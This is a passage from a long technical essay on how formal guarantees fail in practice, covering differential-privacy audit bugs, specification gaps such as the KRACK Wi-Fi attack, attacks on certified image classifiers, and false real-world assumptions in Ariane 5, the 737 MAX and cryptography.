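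The true ε may be far above 2.79, which is the most this attack could demonstrate. In the method's accounting, the privacy loss at each step grows with the square of the ratio of sensitivity to noise, so this bug multiplied that loss by about 17 million. The developers accepted the finding and began increasing the noise, which makes the model much less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two very similar mistakes in other private training code. They recommend checking that the gradient of a whole batch is never longer than the batch size times the claimed sensitivity, a simple test that would have caught this bug.

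According to the paper, about 1,000 models would have been enough to reject the claimed ε with 99 percent confidence, far fewer than were trained. Training 1,000 would have taken roughly eight hours on one graphics processor.

### When an attack fails

The claim could still have been false if the attack had failed. Differential privacy must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set of outputs, but an audit tests only a few pairs and a few ways of telling their outputs apart.

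In *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms*, D'Silva, Nepal and Kanhere (2026) show how much can depend on that choice. They audited PrivDPR, a program that takes a network, such as the connections between users of a social media site, and releases an artificial one with similar properties. Its developers claimed an ε of 0.1 for neighbouring networks, which differ in the connections of a single member. For one test pair, the auditors compared the real network from Anybeat, a social network for music fans, with a copy in which the best-connected user had no connections.

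They ran the program 200 times to choose a threshold and 200 times to evaluate it. When they counted the connections in the released networks, they could tell the two inputs apart well enough to refute the claim. When they looked only at the largest number of connections any one member had, the result was inconclusive. Someone who had used only the second statistic would have missed the violation.

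The power of an audit depends on how close its attack is to the best possible one. Auditors usually don't know this, but they can find out in simple cases. If an algorithm only adds Gaussian noise to a number, mathematicians know both its exact ε and the best attack, so an auditor can check how close the audit's estimate comes to the exact ε. Researchers call an audit tight if its lower bound nearly reaches the proved upper bound. A tight audit would probably have detected a privacy loss even modestly above that bound for the pair of datasets it used, but it doesn't give the same assurance for other pairs.

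### Audits in a single training run

Training hundreds or thousands of models is feasible for handwritten digit recognition but not for large language models. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes an audit that requires training only one model. The auditor prepares many test examples, called canaries, and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor uses the model to guess which canaries were included, and may skip the uncertain ones.

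If the algorithm is (ε, 0)-differentially private, each guess is correct with probability at most

e^ε / (e^ε + 1),

which is 73 percent for an ε of 1 and 98 percent for an ε of 4. Steinke and colleagues prove that the total number of correct guesses is then no more likely to be high than if every guess were an independent trial with this probability. So if an auditor fixes the number of guesses at 100 in advance and gets 90 right, ε is at least about 1.6, with 95 percent confidence.

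In a test on an image classifier with a proved ε of at most 4, this method gave a lower bound of 1.8, even though the auditor could see the model's parameters at every step of training. The canaries reduced the classifier's accuracy by less than 5 percent. The method saves a great deal of computation, but the gap between 1.8 and 4 is so wide that the audit could easily have missed a bug that raised ε from 4 to 6.

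Part of the gap is statistical. All the guesses concern the same model, so they are not independent and Clopper-Pearson intervals no longer apply. A bound that allows for any kind of dependence can be loose. In *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that no earlier one-run method achieved a tight result when δ was above zero, even for plain Gaussian noise. They describe an algorithm's privacy by the whole curve of achievable false positive and false negative rates, and account for the auditor reporting only the most confident guesses. This gave them tight results from one run, including for noise added to random batches. Dorseuil and colleagues found that one-run audits can have the same selection bias as other audits, because auditors have tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result.

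Auditors who have the source code can also test parts of a program separately. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, run a program on one dataset and record the output of every step that adds noise. They then run it on a neighbouring dataset but force those steps to return the recorded outputs. Everything between the noisy steps should be identical in the two runs, and any difference means that private data has leaked into a part of the program that should not depend on it. They also compare the inputs to each noisy step. If a program doubles a count but still declares a sensitivity of 1, adding one record changes the noisy step's input by 2, which exposes the mistake.

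In this way they found 13 privacy violations in 12 open-source libraries, although they stopped at the first bug in each implementation. Their test takes little computation and, unlike an attack on the finished output, locates the fault. But in its basic form it assumes that the noise functions are correct. An attack on the output can in principle detect a leak with any cause, including the rounding of decimal numbers.

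### A division that the proofs left out

An audit cannot detect a mistake that it shares with the proof. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that this has happened with DP-SGD. The standard proof covers the noisy sum of the clipped gradients, but many programs divide this sum before updating the model, either by the number of examples in the batch or by the expected number (the dataset size N times the sampling probability q). Earlier audits, including the one-run audits of Steinke and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues, tested the undivided sum.

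Dividing by a fixed number is harmless, because an attacker could do the same division without seeing the data. But if the neighbouring dataset has one more record, the expected batch size rises from Nq to (N + 1)q. The larger divisor also shrinks the noise, so an attacker can learn which dataset was used by measuring the size of the noise. With five records instead of four, the noise is 20 percent smaller. A model with 26,010 parameters provides 26,010 samples of noise at every step, enough for an attacker who knows the gradients to measure the size of the noise to within about half a percent. Wang and colleagues prove that their privacy bound for the divided sum becomes weaker as the number of parameters grows, while the standard bound stays the same.

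In audits on standard image datasets, all four training methods tested (DPSUR, DPSGD-HF, DP-FETA and PrivImage) showed leakage above the claimed bound. Three of them rely on Opacus, Meta's library for private training.

The measurements come from an extreme setting, with four records against five and a single training step. The auditors also chose a high noise level because it makes the discrepancy easier to see. For the three methods that use Opacus, they re-implemented the released code with a library version that matched the published descriptions, rather than testing the code unchanged. They proved that the leakage exceeds the standard bound when every record is in every batch. For smaller batches, they showed only that the guarantee they could derive is weaker, so the actual leakage remains unknown.

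For datasets of realistic size, Wang and colleagues calculated bounds but ran no attacks. With 60,000 images, the guarantees of the three methods that divide by the expected batch size were still noticeably weaker than claimed, while DPSUR, which divides by the actual batch size, stayed close to its claim. But at this scale, one extra record changes the size of the noise by only one part in 60,000, and an attacker who sees 1.5 million parameters can measure that size only to about one part in 1,700. The difference in a single step is therefore about 0.03 standard deviations, and it would take more than a thousand steps to add up to one standard deviation.

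The result also depends on which datasets count as neighbours. Wang and colleagues add or remove a record, which is the usual definition when the size of the dataset is secret. Cebere and colleagues explain that when the size is public, the standard definition is that neighbours differ by replacing one record with another. N is then the same for both datasets, so dividing by the expected batch size does no harm. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) notes that an influential earlier analysis of DP-SGD used this second definition. However, switching to it while keeping the same ε typically requires about twice as much noise. It would be better to divide by a constant that does not depend on the data.

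Recent versions of Opacus come close to this by rounding the expected batch size down to a whole number. With a sampling probability of 0.5 percent, datasets of 60,000 and 60,001 records both give a divisor of 300, and Wang and colleagues prove that the standard guarantee holds when the divisors match. But a dataset of 59,999 records gives a divisor of 299. Adding one record to it changes the noise by one part in 300, which an attacker with access to 1.5 million parameters could detect in a single step. Only one dataset size in 200 has this problem, but differential privacy has to hold for every size.

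Wang and colleagues credit Lebeda and colleagues with pointing out earlier that the division could invalidate the standard bound. They also cite an audit of Opacus by Cebere and colleagues, which measured an ε of about 2.5 on small datasets where the library reported 1.2, but found no such gap on large ones. Nobody seems to have published a reply to Wang and colleagues' paper, which appeared in May 2026. The code does differ from the proof, but nobody has measured how much this weakens privacy in an ordinary training run.

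### Shuffled batches

Code also usually forms batches differently than the proof assumes. The standard proof assumes Poisson sampling, in which each record has an independent chance q of joining each batch. If q is 1 percent, a record has a 37 percent chance of not being used in 100 steps, and this uncertainty helps hide the record. Most programs instead shuffle the dataset and cut it into batches of equal size, so they use every record exactly once per pass. Shuffling is faster because the program doesn't need random access to the whole dataset, and graphics processors work best with batches of a fixed size.

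Nobody knows how to calculate a tight guarantee for shuffling, so developers often shuffle but report the ε for Poisson sampling. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* that the two methods' guarantees can differ substantially. They analyzed a single pass through the data in a simplified version of DP-SGD.

Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, measured the difference by attacking models trained with shuffled batches. Their results include these:

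| Setting | Reported ε | Measured lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Published settings for Places-365 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| Published settings for CIFAR-10 | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| Small network on images of clothing, batches of 100 | 1.0 | 3.46 |
| Same network, batches of 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.96 |

For the two published settings, the attacker could choose the gradients of every record, which would make the trained model useless. For the clothing images, the attacker controlled only the target record's gradient and one other in each batch. When Annamalai and colleagues let the attacker control only the target's gradient, the audit could heavily underestimate the leakage. They accept that large gaps often appear only with small batches and strong attackers, but point out that differential privacy is supposed to hold for any settings and against any attacker.

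The audit has a statistical weakness because Annamalai and colleagues, following common practice, chose the best threshold on the same runs they used to measure leakage. The excess for CIFAR-10 is only 2 percent, so even the smallest correction that Dorseuil and colleagues found for other audits would remove it. Choosing the threshold this way is less likely to explain a measured value of 3.46 against a reported 1.0, and the mathematical proof of a gap doesn't rely on attacks.

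Some programs shuffle the data incompletely, either by shuffling only part of it at a time or by dividing it into batches and then shuffling the order of the batches. Annamalai and colleagues found such variants in 2.6 percent of the public code repositories they examined for non-private training. When they tested these variants in private training with a reported ε of 0.1, they measured an ε of at least 0.29 for partial shuffling and at least 1.00 for batch shuffling.

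Developers can close the gap by changing the code to match the proof. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extends the earlier result to training with many passes through the data and introduces a practical way to do Poisson sampling on large datasets by spreading the work over many machines.

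## When the specification leaves out what matters

Suppose a programmer wants a verified sorting routine and specifies that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it. A routine that returns an empty list for every input meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The proof takes one line and covers every possible input, but a shop that used the routine to sort its orders by date would lose all of them.

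If a sorting routine's output only has to be in order and as long as the input, the routine can return a list of zeros. If the output must also contain the same values, the routine can still turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 1, 3. The usual solution is to require a permutation of the input, in which every value appears exactly as often as before. Even with this specification, someone who sorts an alphabetical staff list by department may expect the names within each department to stay in alphabetical order, which it does not require. The specification also sets no limit on running time.

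Testing the proved property cannot reveal such a gap. If a tester runs the empty-list routine a million times and checks only that the outputs are in ascending order, every run will pass. To find the fault, the tester has to compare the outputs with what people wanted.

### What researchers had proved about Wi-Fi

In 2017, WPA2 was the standard security protocol for Wi-Fi. When a laptop or phone (the client) joins a network, it and the access point exchange four messages, called the four-way handshake. Both sides already share a secret, which may be the network password.

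1. The access point sends a random number.
2. The client chooses its own random number, calculates a new encryption key from the secret and both numbers, and sends its number to the access point.
3. The access point calculates the same key and sends a confirmation, along with a second key for broadcasts to all clients. The client then installs both keys, which means that it starts using them.
4. The client confirms, and the access point installs the new key too.

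*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proved that this handshake keeps the new key secret and ensures that each side is really communicating with the other.

The client then uses the key to encrypt its traffic. For each packet, it generates a string of random-looking bits, called the keystream, from the key and a packet number. It combines the keystream with the data using XOR, which gives 0 where two bits are equal and 1 where they differ. Installing a key sets the packet number to zero, and the number increases with every packet. Other researchers had proved that this kind of encryption is secure as long as no packet number is used twice with the same key.

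### How the attack worked

Mathy Vanhoef, a security researcher, was checking some claims about OpenBSD's Wi-Fi code for another paper when he noticed the function that installs the key. He wondered what would happen if the code called it twice. This can happen when message 4 is lost on its way to the access point. The access point then sends message 3 again, and the client reinstalls the same key and resets the packet number to zero.

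In 2017, Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published a way to cause this deliberately, called the key reinstallation attack, or KRACK. The attacker imitates the access point on a different radio channel, relays the first three messages and blocks the fourth. By now the client has installed the key and may send some encrypted packets. The access point repeats message 3, the attacker passes it on, and the client restarts its packet numbering from zero, so its next packets use the same keystreams as the earlier ones.

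Suppose a keystream begins 1011. A packet that begins 0110 becomes 1101. After the reset, a packet that begins 1100 becomes 0111. XORing the two encrypted packets cancels out the keystream and leaves 1010, the XOR of the two original packets. An attacker who can guess the first packet, as is often possible with network traffic, can XOR 0110 with 1010 to get the second packet, 1100, without learning the key.

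Android 6 phones were easier to attack. Their software erased the key from memory after installing it, as a remark in the Wi-Fi standard suggested, so a second installation used an all-zero key.

None of this contradicted the proofs. The key from the handshake stayed secret, even on Android, where the phone stopped using it. The attacker could not impersonate either side during the handshake. The proofs about encryption were also correct, but their assumption that packet numbers never repeat did not hold. In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that people had examined the handshake and the encryption closely, but apparently not the combination of the two.

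Years of attempts to steal the key would have failed, and a tester might have taken this as strong evidence of security. Discarding message 4 and watching the packet numbers would have been a much simpler test. The fault could occur without an attacker if radio noise destroyed the message.

The 2005 proof by He and colleagues missed the attack because of its model as well as its specification. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) lists three simplifications in the proof, any one of which would have hidden the attack. The proof included no explicit properties of the encryption, which is a gap in the specification. It treated the handshake as a straight sequence of steps, so its model could not represent a packet number being reset. It also assumed that the broadcast key's sequence number only ever increases, which is false for devices that follow the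 standard. If He and colleagues had added "packet numbers never repeat" to the specification and changed nothing else, they could have proved that too, because it was true in their model.

The first repairs had no proof either. Vanhoef and Piessens suggested countermeasures, the standards body IEEE adopted a slightly different one, and in 2018 the pair found new variants that bypassed both. Cremers and colleagues then built a much more detailed model, including repeated messages and a sleep mode that the newer attacks had used. They pessimistically assumed that an attacker who sees a repeated packet number learns the key.

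Without patches, their model reproduces the KRACK attacks, which is good evidence that it includes the relevant behaviour. They then proved that two patches are enough to keep the keys secret and the handshake authentic. One stops the client from resetting the packet number of a key already in use, and the other makes the client delete the broadcast key before going to sleep.

Even this specification does not cover replayed broadcasts. If a client reinstalls a broadcast key, an attacker may be able to replay old broadcasts to it without violating secrecy or authentication as Cremers and colleagues define them. They found no such reinstallation in the patched protocol, but did not prove it impossible.

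### Distance between images

Certificates for image classifiers also depend on a specification that only approximates what people want. People want a classifier to give the same label to images that look the same, and certificates use a small distance between pixel values as a stand-in. This is still common. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), for example, requires the attacker's change to be imperceptible and formalizes this requirement as a ball of nearby images.

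Two images can look the same even when the ℓ₂ distance between them is larger than a certificate covers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The ℓ₂ distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. Brightening the whole image by one step out of 255, which nobody would notice, gives a distance of √150,528 / 255, or about 1.5. Certified distances for such images are often below 1, so a certificate may not cover even this change.

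Enlarging the ball creates the opposite problem. To allow for brightening by five steps, the ball needs a radius of about 7.6, but a ball that size also contains images in which 19 pixels have changed from white to black. That may be enough to turn a 3 into an 8 on a distant speed-limit sign, in which case a classifier that gives every image in the ball the same label must misread one of the signs. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) calls such distances "neither necessary nor sufficient" for capturing whether two images look alike.

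*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) exploits this gap with the Shadow Attack, which changes an image step by step until the classifier mislabels it. The attack penalises changes to the average colour, abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and changes that affect red, green and blue differently. The remaining changes are mostly smooth lightening and darkening, which can move the image a large distance from the original but still be hard to see.

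The attack also obtains a certificate for the wrong label. With randomized smoothing, the certificate depends on the vote among the noisy copies. If σ is the noise level and the winning label has a probability of at least p on a noisy copy, the certified radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64, whether the winning label is right or wrong. The attacker therefore looks for an image whose noisy copies nearly all get the same wrong label.

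For small photographs at this noise level, Ghiasi and colleagues' attack images had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural images. On the larger images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the attack images had smaller radii than natural ones at two of the three noise levels. The attackers tried only ten wrong labels per ImageNet image to save computation.

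They also attacked networks trained to tolerate a change of 8/255 in every pixel value. On average, the nine smaller networks gave 33 percent of the attack images a wrong label and a certificate, while only 28 percent of ordinary images got a correct label and a certificate.

Every one of these certificates is true, but each covers only images near the attack image, and the original is too far away.

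Later attacks need smaller changes. *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2026) restricts the changes to the parts of an image that most influence the classifier. In one example, the original image had a certified radius of 0.40. The Shadow Attack moved it a distance of 13.3 and obtained a certificate of radius 1.14 for a wrong label. The new attack moved it a distance of only 4 and obtained a radius of 1.23. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 image, a distance of 4 changes each pixel by less than three brightness steps.

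At the lowest noise level, the new attack succeeded almost every time against a group of three networks that vote together, while the Shadow Attack succeeded about 40 percent of the time. The most effective defence tested, which uses a diffusion model to remove noise before classification, also failed often.

These attacks assume that the attacker has full access to the network, and forcing a particular wrong label is harder than forcing any wrong label. The evidence that people would not notice the changes is also limited. Vo and colleagues asked people whether an image from the new attack or one from the old attack looked more natural, and people chose the new attack's image 58 to 74 percent of the time. This shows the new attack is less visible than the old one, but not that people would mistake its images for unaltered photographs.

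To measure similarity better, researchers have trained neural networks to judge how alike two images look, but *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions* notes that attackers can fool all of these networks too. A certificate based on such a network would therefore need a further guarantee about the network itself.

### How to test a specification

The simplest way to test a specification is to try examples with known answers. A specification for sorting should accept the output 1, 3, 3 for the input 3, 1, 3, and reject both 1, 1, 3 and an empty list. Correct examples are useful too, because a specification can be too strict. If it requires each number to be larger than the one before, it rejects 1, 3, 3.

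*IronSpec*, a 2024 framework, provides a method for this kind of testing of formal specifications. It combines automatic sanity checks, small proofs that developers write to test a specification, and deliberate changes to the specification. Its developers tried it on specifications including those of six real verified codebases and found ten bugs, at least one in each of the six. Other researchers have found specification errors in verified distributed systems and in libcrux, a verified cryptographic library.

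Another approach is mutation testing, which makes small changes to the code and checks whether it still meets the specification. For example, merge sort combines two sorted lists, then copies any leftover numbers to the end. Without the copying step, the routine loses numbers, but its output is still in ascending order. If the verifier accepts the altered routine, the specification is too weak.

In two case studies, *Towards Strengthening Formal Specifications with Mutation Model Checking* (2023) found that specifications detected only 40 and 60 percent of randomly generated changes to a model. Some of the undetected changes may have been harmless, because a change may have no effect on behaviour or may affect only a choice the developers left open on purpose, such as the order of employees within a department.

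*Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems*, Ji's 2024 thesis, describes a tool called FAST that uses a project's ordinary tests to separate mistaken omissions from a specification from deliberate ones. The tool generates variants of the code and keeps those that still meet the specification. If the project's tests reject one of these variants, the developers evidently cared about the behaviour it breaks but did not put it in the specification. Ji applied FAST to two open-source codebases with formal verification and confirmed 13 blind spots in one specification and 21 in the other.

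Ji and Xu explain in *Finding Specification Blind Spots via Fuzz Testing* that the method relies on the code, the tests and the specification all coming from the same requirements. It works when a requirement is missing from the specification but present in the code and the tests. It would probably not have found KRACK, because the existing code reinstalled keys and evidently no test failed because of it.

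Checking a specification with a second tool can also reveal mistakes in it. Engineers at Amazon Web Services used CBMC, a bounded model checker, to verify a library of basic C code. A bounded model checker limits the size of a program's data, translates the program into a logical formula, and searches for an input that violates the specification. *Verifying Verified Code* (Priya, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a year spent adapting all 169 of the library's proofs to another checker, SeaHorn, and most of them to two other tools. The researchers found no new bugs in the library, but they found several in its specifications.

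One of these concerned a buffer, a block of memory with a capacity and a current length. A buffer with no memory behind it should have a capacity of zero, but the specification required only a length of zero. It therefore allowed an empty buffer to have a nonzero capacity but no memory. Other conditions in the proofs ensured that memory was always present, so this mistake never caused a proof to fail.

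Another specification checked a property only if a number was both less than b − 5 and at least b + 5. No number satisfies both conditions, so the check never ran. This is the same vacuous truth that can make a faulty car controller look safe. Priya and colleagues found the error, which may have gone unnoticed for several years, by automatically checking whether each statement a proof was supposed to verify could be reached.

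A third mistake was in a simplified substitute for a function that deletes an entry from a table. The substitute did not reduce the count of entries, which hid an error in another specification. Amazon's engineers responded to the report about the buffer with a large audit of their proofs, and found and fixed many similar problems. Priya and colleagues say they don't know what bugs remain.

### Specifications written by language models

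Language models can translate ordinary sentences into formal specifications, which could save developers a lot of work. But a translation can be grammatically correct and still have the wrong meaning. Take the rule "log in before reading the data". In temporal logic, which describes the order of events, F means "at some point" and U means "until". The formula

F login ∧ F read

is valid, but it requires only that both events happen at some point, so it permits reading first. The formula

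(¬read) U login

forbids reading until a login has happened. A program that checks only the grammar would accept either.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of language-model agents, most of them on how to specify, check or enforce what agents may do. On one benchmark, models translated descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a language for specifying possible actions, starting conditions and goals. The translations usually had valid syntax, but only 24.8 to 34.2 percent had the same meaning as the original description.

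These numbers come from a single benchmark, and the review covers studies from as early as 2022, so they may not describe current models. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the field's nine main claims, and expect further studies to produce substantially different figures. The type of error matters more here than its frequency, because if a model misunderstands a rule, a verifier can correctly prove that a plan obeys the misunderstood version.

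If the same model writes the code, the tests and the specification, all three may contain the same misunderstanding. A method such as FAST, which detects disagreements between them, would then miss it.

### Are specifications easier to get right than code?

Sceptics argue that verification only moves mistakes from the code to the specification. Priya and colleagues quote an earlier paper by Moy and Wallenburg: "Writing specifications can be as error-prone as writing programs". Their own results seem to support this, since they found mistakes in the specifications but none in the code.

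Defenders of verification reply that specifications are usually shorter than code and therefore easier to review. A complete specification of sorting takes two lines and applies to every sorting routine, however complicated.

A better reply is that a proof compares the specification with the code, even if both are equally likely to contain mistakes. If the specification requires something the code doesn't do, the proof fails and someone investigates. A mistake in the specification can survive only if the code satisfies it anyway. This rules out many mistakes, but it is least effective against omissions, because a specification that requires less is easier to satisfy. The result at Amazon fits this explanation. Verification may well have removed the bugs from the code while leaving weak or empty specifications in place, because their proofs still succeeded.

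Reviewers have similar difficulty with omissions, because they have to think of a missing line themselves rather than spot an error in a written one. They also need to agree on what the specification is for. Xu's *Not All Move Specifications Are Created Equal* reports three popular views of this among developers who were starting to verify the Diem payment network. Without coordination, such differences can leave some parts of a system with much stronger guarantees than others.

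WPA2 shows that a short specification can be of little help. The secrecy property fits in a sentence, and any reviewer would have approved it. But the standard behind it is more than 3,000 pages long, and Green complains that it doesn't formally describe the handshake's states and that outside researchers found it hard to obtain. Vanhoef discovered the missing condition by reading an implementation.

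## When assumptions about the world are false

The proofs about Wi-Fi encryption assumed that packet numbers do not repeat, which a tester could have checked on any phone. Other guarantees depend on assumptions about how fast a vehicle moves, how people react, whether new data resemble old data, or whether a mathematical problem is hard. These assumptions need different tests, and some have no conclusive test.

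Official inquiries have documented two failures of this kind in detail, the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 and the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. Neither system had a machine-checked proof. Engineers had cleared the rocket's software by analysis and review, and the aircraft had passed official certification. But in both cases the safety argument depended on assumptions, as a proof does, and a proof with the same assumptions would have given no more protection.

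### A rocket that accelerated faster

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 veered off course about 30 seconds after lift-off, broke up and exploded. The rocket measured its orientation and movement with two inertial reference units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), both units stopped when their software tried to convert a number that was too large into a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767.

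It was a by-product of aligning the units, which makes sense only while the rocket is on the launch pad. On Ariane 4, the alignment program kept running for about the first 40 seconds of flight so that the crew could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the project kept it because the software had worked well on Ariane 4.

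Engineers had looked for conversions that could fail in this way and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four, because they wanted to use no more than 80 percent of the computer's capacity. They reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or far below the maximum. This was true for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times faster, and the number that overflowed depended on horizontal speed. For example, a number that peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4 would have looked safe, but five times that is 50,000, which is above the maximum.

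The project's partners, at several levels of contract, jointly made the false assumption that this number would stay within range. They also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification. The board found no sign that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables. The code also didn't explain why they were unprotected, so outside reviewers had little chance of noticing the assumption.

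A ground test would have exposed the problem. Testers could have put an inertial reference unit on a turntable and fed it the acceleration signals predicted for an Ariane 5 flight. After the accident, simulations with the real software and trajectory reproduced the failure.

The project simulated many complete flights, but with software stand-ins for the two units. It had planned to connect real ones but dropped the idea in 1992, partly because the units had already passed their own tests and partly because the artificial signals would not have been precise enough. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought it risky to assume that separate tests, or years of use on Ariane 4, had validated the units for a new rocket. Neither the simulations nor the Ariane 4 flights could have exposed this fault.

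### Pilots who had to react at once

In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. On both flights, a program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air.

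The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side, but a high reading from either one was enough to activate MCAS. On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees more than the right, and on the Ethiopian flight about 59 degrees more. The FAA (2021), the US aviation regulator, listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue in its review of the redesigned aircraft.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing analysed the hazard of MCAS activating when it shouldn't. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement, counter it immediately, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. It therefore rated the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determines how strict the equipment requirements are, and the requirements for "major"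 allowed a design that one faulty sensor could trigger.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models. They were based on FAA guidance, and the FAA approved the resulting analysis.

Boeing tested how pilots reacted in a simulator, but the testers moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a false sensor reading. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the controls become heavier and noticed the nose drop. On the real flights, the false reading also set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, and alerts that the left and right airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. If Boeing had simulated a false reading and all the alerts it causes, with crews who did not expect it, the test would very probably have shown that the assumption was false.

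Three crews faced this combination, and NTSB investigators found that none of them reacted as Boeing had assumed. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew countered several activations before the captain switched off the electric trim. The captain then switched it back on, saw the problem return, and switched it off for good, and the flight landed safely. The crew on the next flight countered more than 20 activations in six minutes but eventually lost control. The Ethiopian crew apparently switched off the trim, but the aircraft was still pushing nose-down. The switches were apparently back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS then activated again.

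The analysis also treated a fault and the pilots' reaction to it as independent, although the same sensor caused both the unwanted movement and the distracting alarms. As a hypothetical example, if a sensor fails on one flight in 100,000 and pilots mishandle one simple stabiliser fault in 1,000, multiplying the two gives one accident in 100 million flights. But if the alarms cause pilots to mishandle half of these faults, the accident rate is one in 200,000 flights, 500 times higher.

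Assumptions about people are expensive to test well. If 30 crews in a simulator all react in time, the 3/n bound shows only that fewer than about one crew in ten would fail, and even that assumes the crews are typical and don't expect trouble. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry found no method for evaluating how likely human error is with a particular design. In 2019, the NTSB asked the FAA to develop tools for validating such assumptions.

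### Data that stop resembling the old data

Statistical guarantees often assume that new cases come from the same source as old ones. Conformal prediction is a good example because its guarantee is easy to test. It turns any model's predictions into ranges that contain the true answer with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent.

For example, a company that predicts delivery times might set aside a calibration set of 999 past deliveries that it did not use to train its model, then sort the model's errors on them by size. If the 900th smallest error is 25 minutes, the company gives every new customer a range of 25 minutes on either side of the predicted time.

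The proof starts by pooling the new delivery with the 999 old ones. If all 1,000 could equally well have come in any order, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. So, ignoring ties, there is a 90 percent chance that it is among the 900 smallest, in which case the delivery arrives within the range. The proof works even if the model is bad, since a bad model just produces wider ranges. But it does require the new delivery to be interchangeable with the old ones, which may be false once it starts to snow.

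To test the promise, the company can count how many of the next 1,000 deliveries arrive within their ranges. It should expect 900, with a standard error of

√(1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 9.5.

If only 860 do, the result is 4.2 standard errors too low. If true coverage were 90 percent and deliveries were independent, a result this low would occur less than once in 25,000 tests.

This calculation needs a large calibration set. With only 999 calibration deliveries, the 25-minute limit is uncertain, and its coverage varies from one calibration set to another with a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points. That is as large as the standard error of the test, and including this variation reduces the discrepancy from 4.2 standard errors to 3.0. With 100,000 calibration deliveries, the variation is negligible.

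A low count could mean that conditions have changed or that the code is wrong. A common mistake is to calibrate on the training data, where the model's errors are unusually small. To tell which explanation is right, the company can repeat the test on old deliveries that it chose at random and did not use for training or calibration. If coverage is 90 percent on those and 86 percent on new deliveries, conditions have changed. If it is 86 percent on both, the code is probably wrong. A test on old deliveries alone cannot detect a change in conditions, because random selection makes those deliveries interchangeable with the calibration set.

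Small changes can go unnoticed even in new data. If coverage has fallen from 90 to 88 percent, a test with 1,000 deliveries and a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent detects the drop only about 63 percent of the time. The guarantee also applies only to average coverage. If 80 percent of deliveries are in town with 95 percent coverage and 20 percent are in the countryside with 70 percent, overall coverage is exactly 90 percent, so the guarantee holds even though rural customers get much worse service.

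### Problems that nobody can solve yet

Security proofs in cryptography usually show that anyone who can break a scheme can also solve some mathematical problem. In Michael Rabin's 1979 scheme, the public key is a large number N, the product of two secret primes. The sender encrypts a message by squaring it and keeping the remainder after division by N, so decrypting means finding square roots.

Someone who wants to factor N = 77 could pick the number 10, whose square leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77, and give 23 to a decryption program. If the program returns 45, whose square also leaves 23, then the difference 45 − 10 = 35 shares the factor 7 with 77. About half the time the program will return 10 or 67 instead, which doesn't help, but the attacker can try again with another number. A program that reliably decrypts without the secret primes would therefore make factoring easy,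 so if factoring is hard, decrypting without the primes must be hard too.

Nobody has proved that the problems behind public-key encryption are hard. The main reason to believe they are is that capable people have tried to solve them and failed. Each failed attempt is a test of the hardness assumption, and it provides stronger evidence the more likely it was to succeed if the problem were easy.

SIKE seemed to have passed such tests. It let two parties agree on a secret key, and its designers intended it to be safe even against quantum computers. Its security depended on the difficulty of finding a hidden map, called an isogeny, between two elliptic curves. In *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, Castryck and Decru (2023) date the method behind SIKE to 2011 and report that the best general attack before theirs took around the fourth root of p steps, where p is a large prime that both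 parties know. In the smallest version of SIKE, p has 434 bits, so that attack would take roughly 2¹⁰⁸ steps. A billion computers, each doing a billion steps a second, would need about 15 million years.

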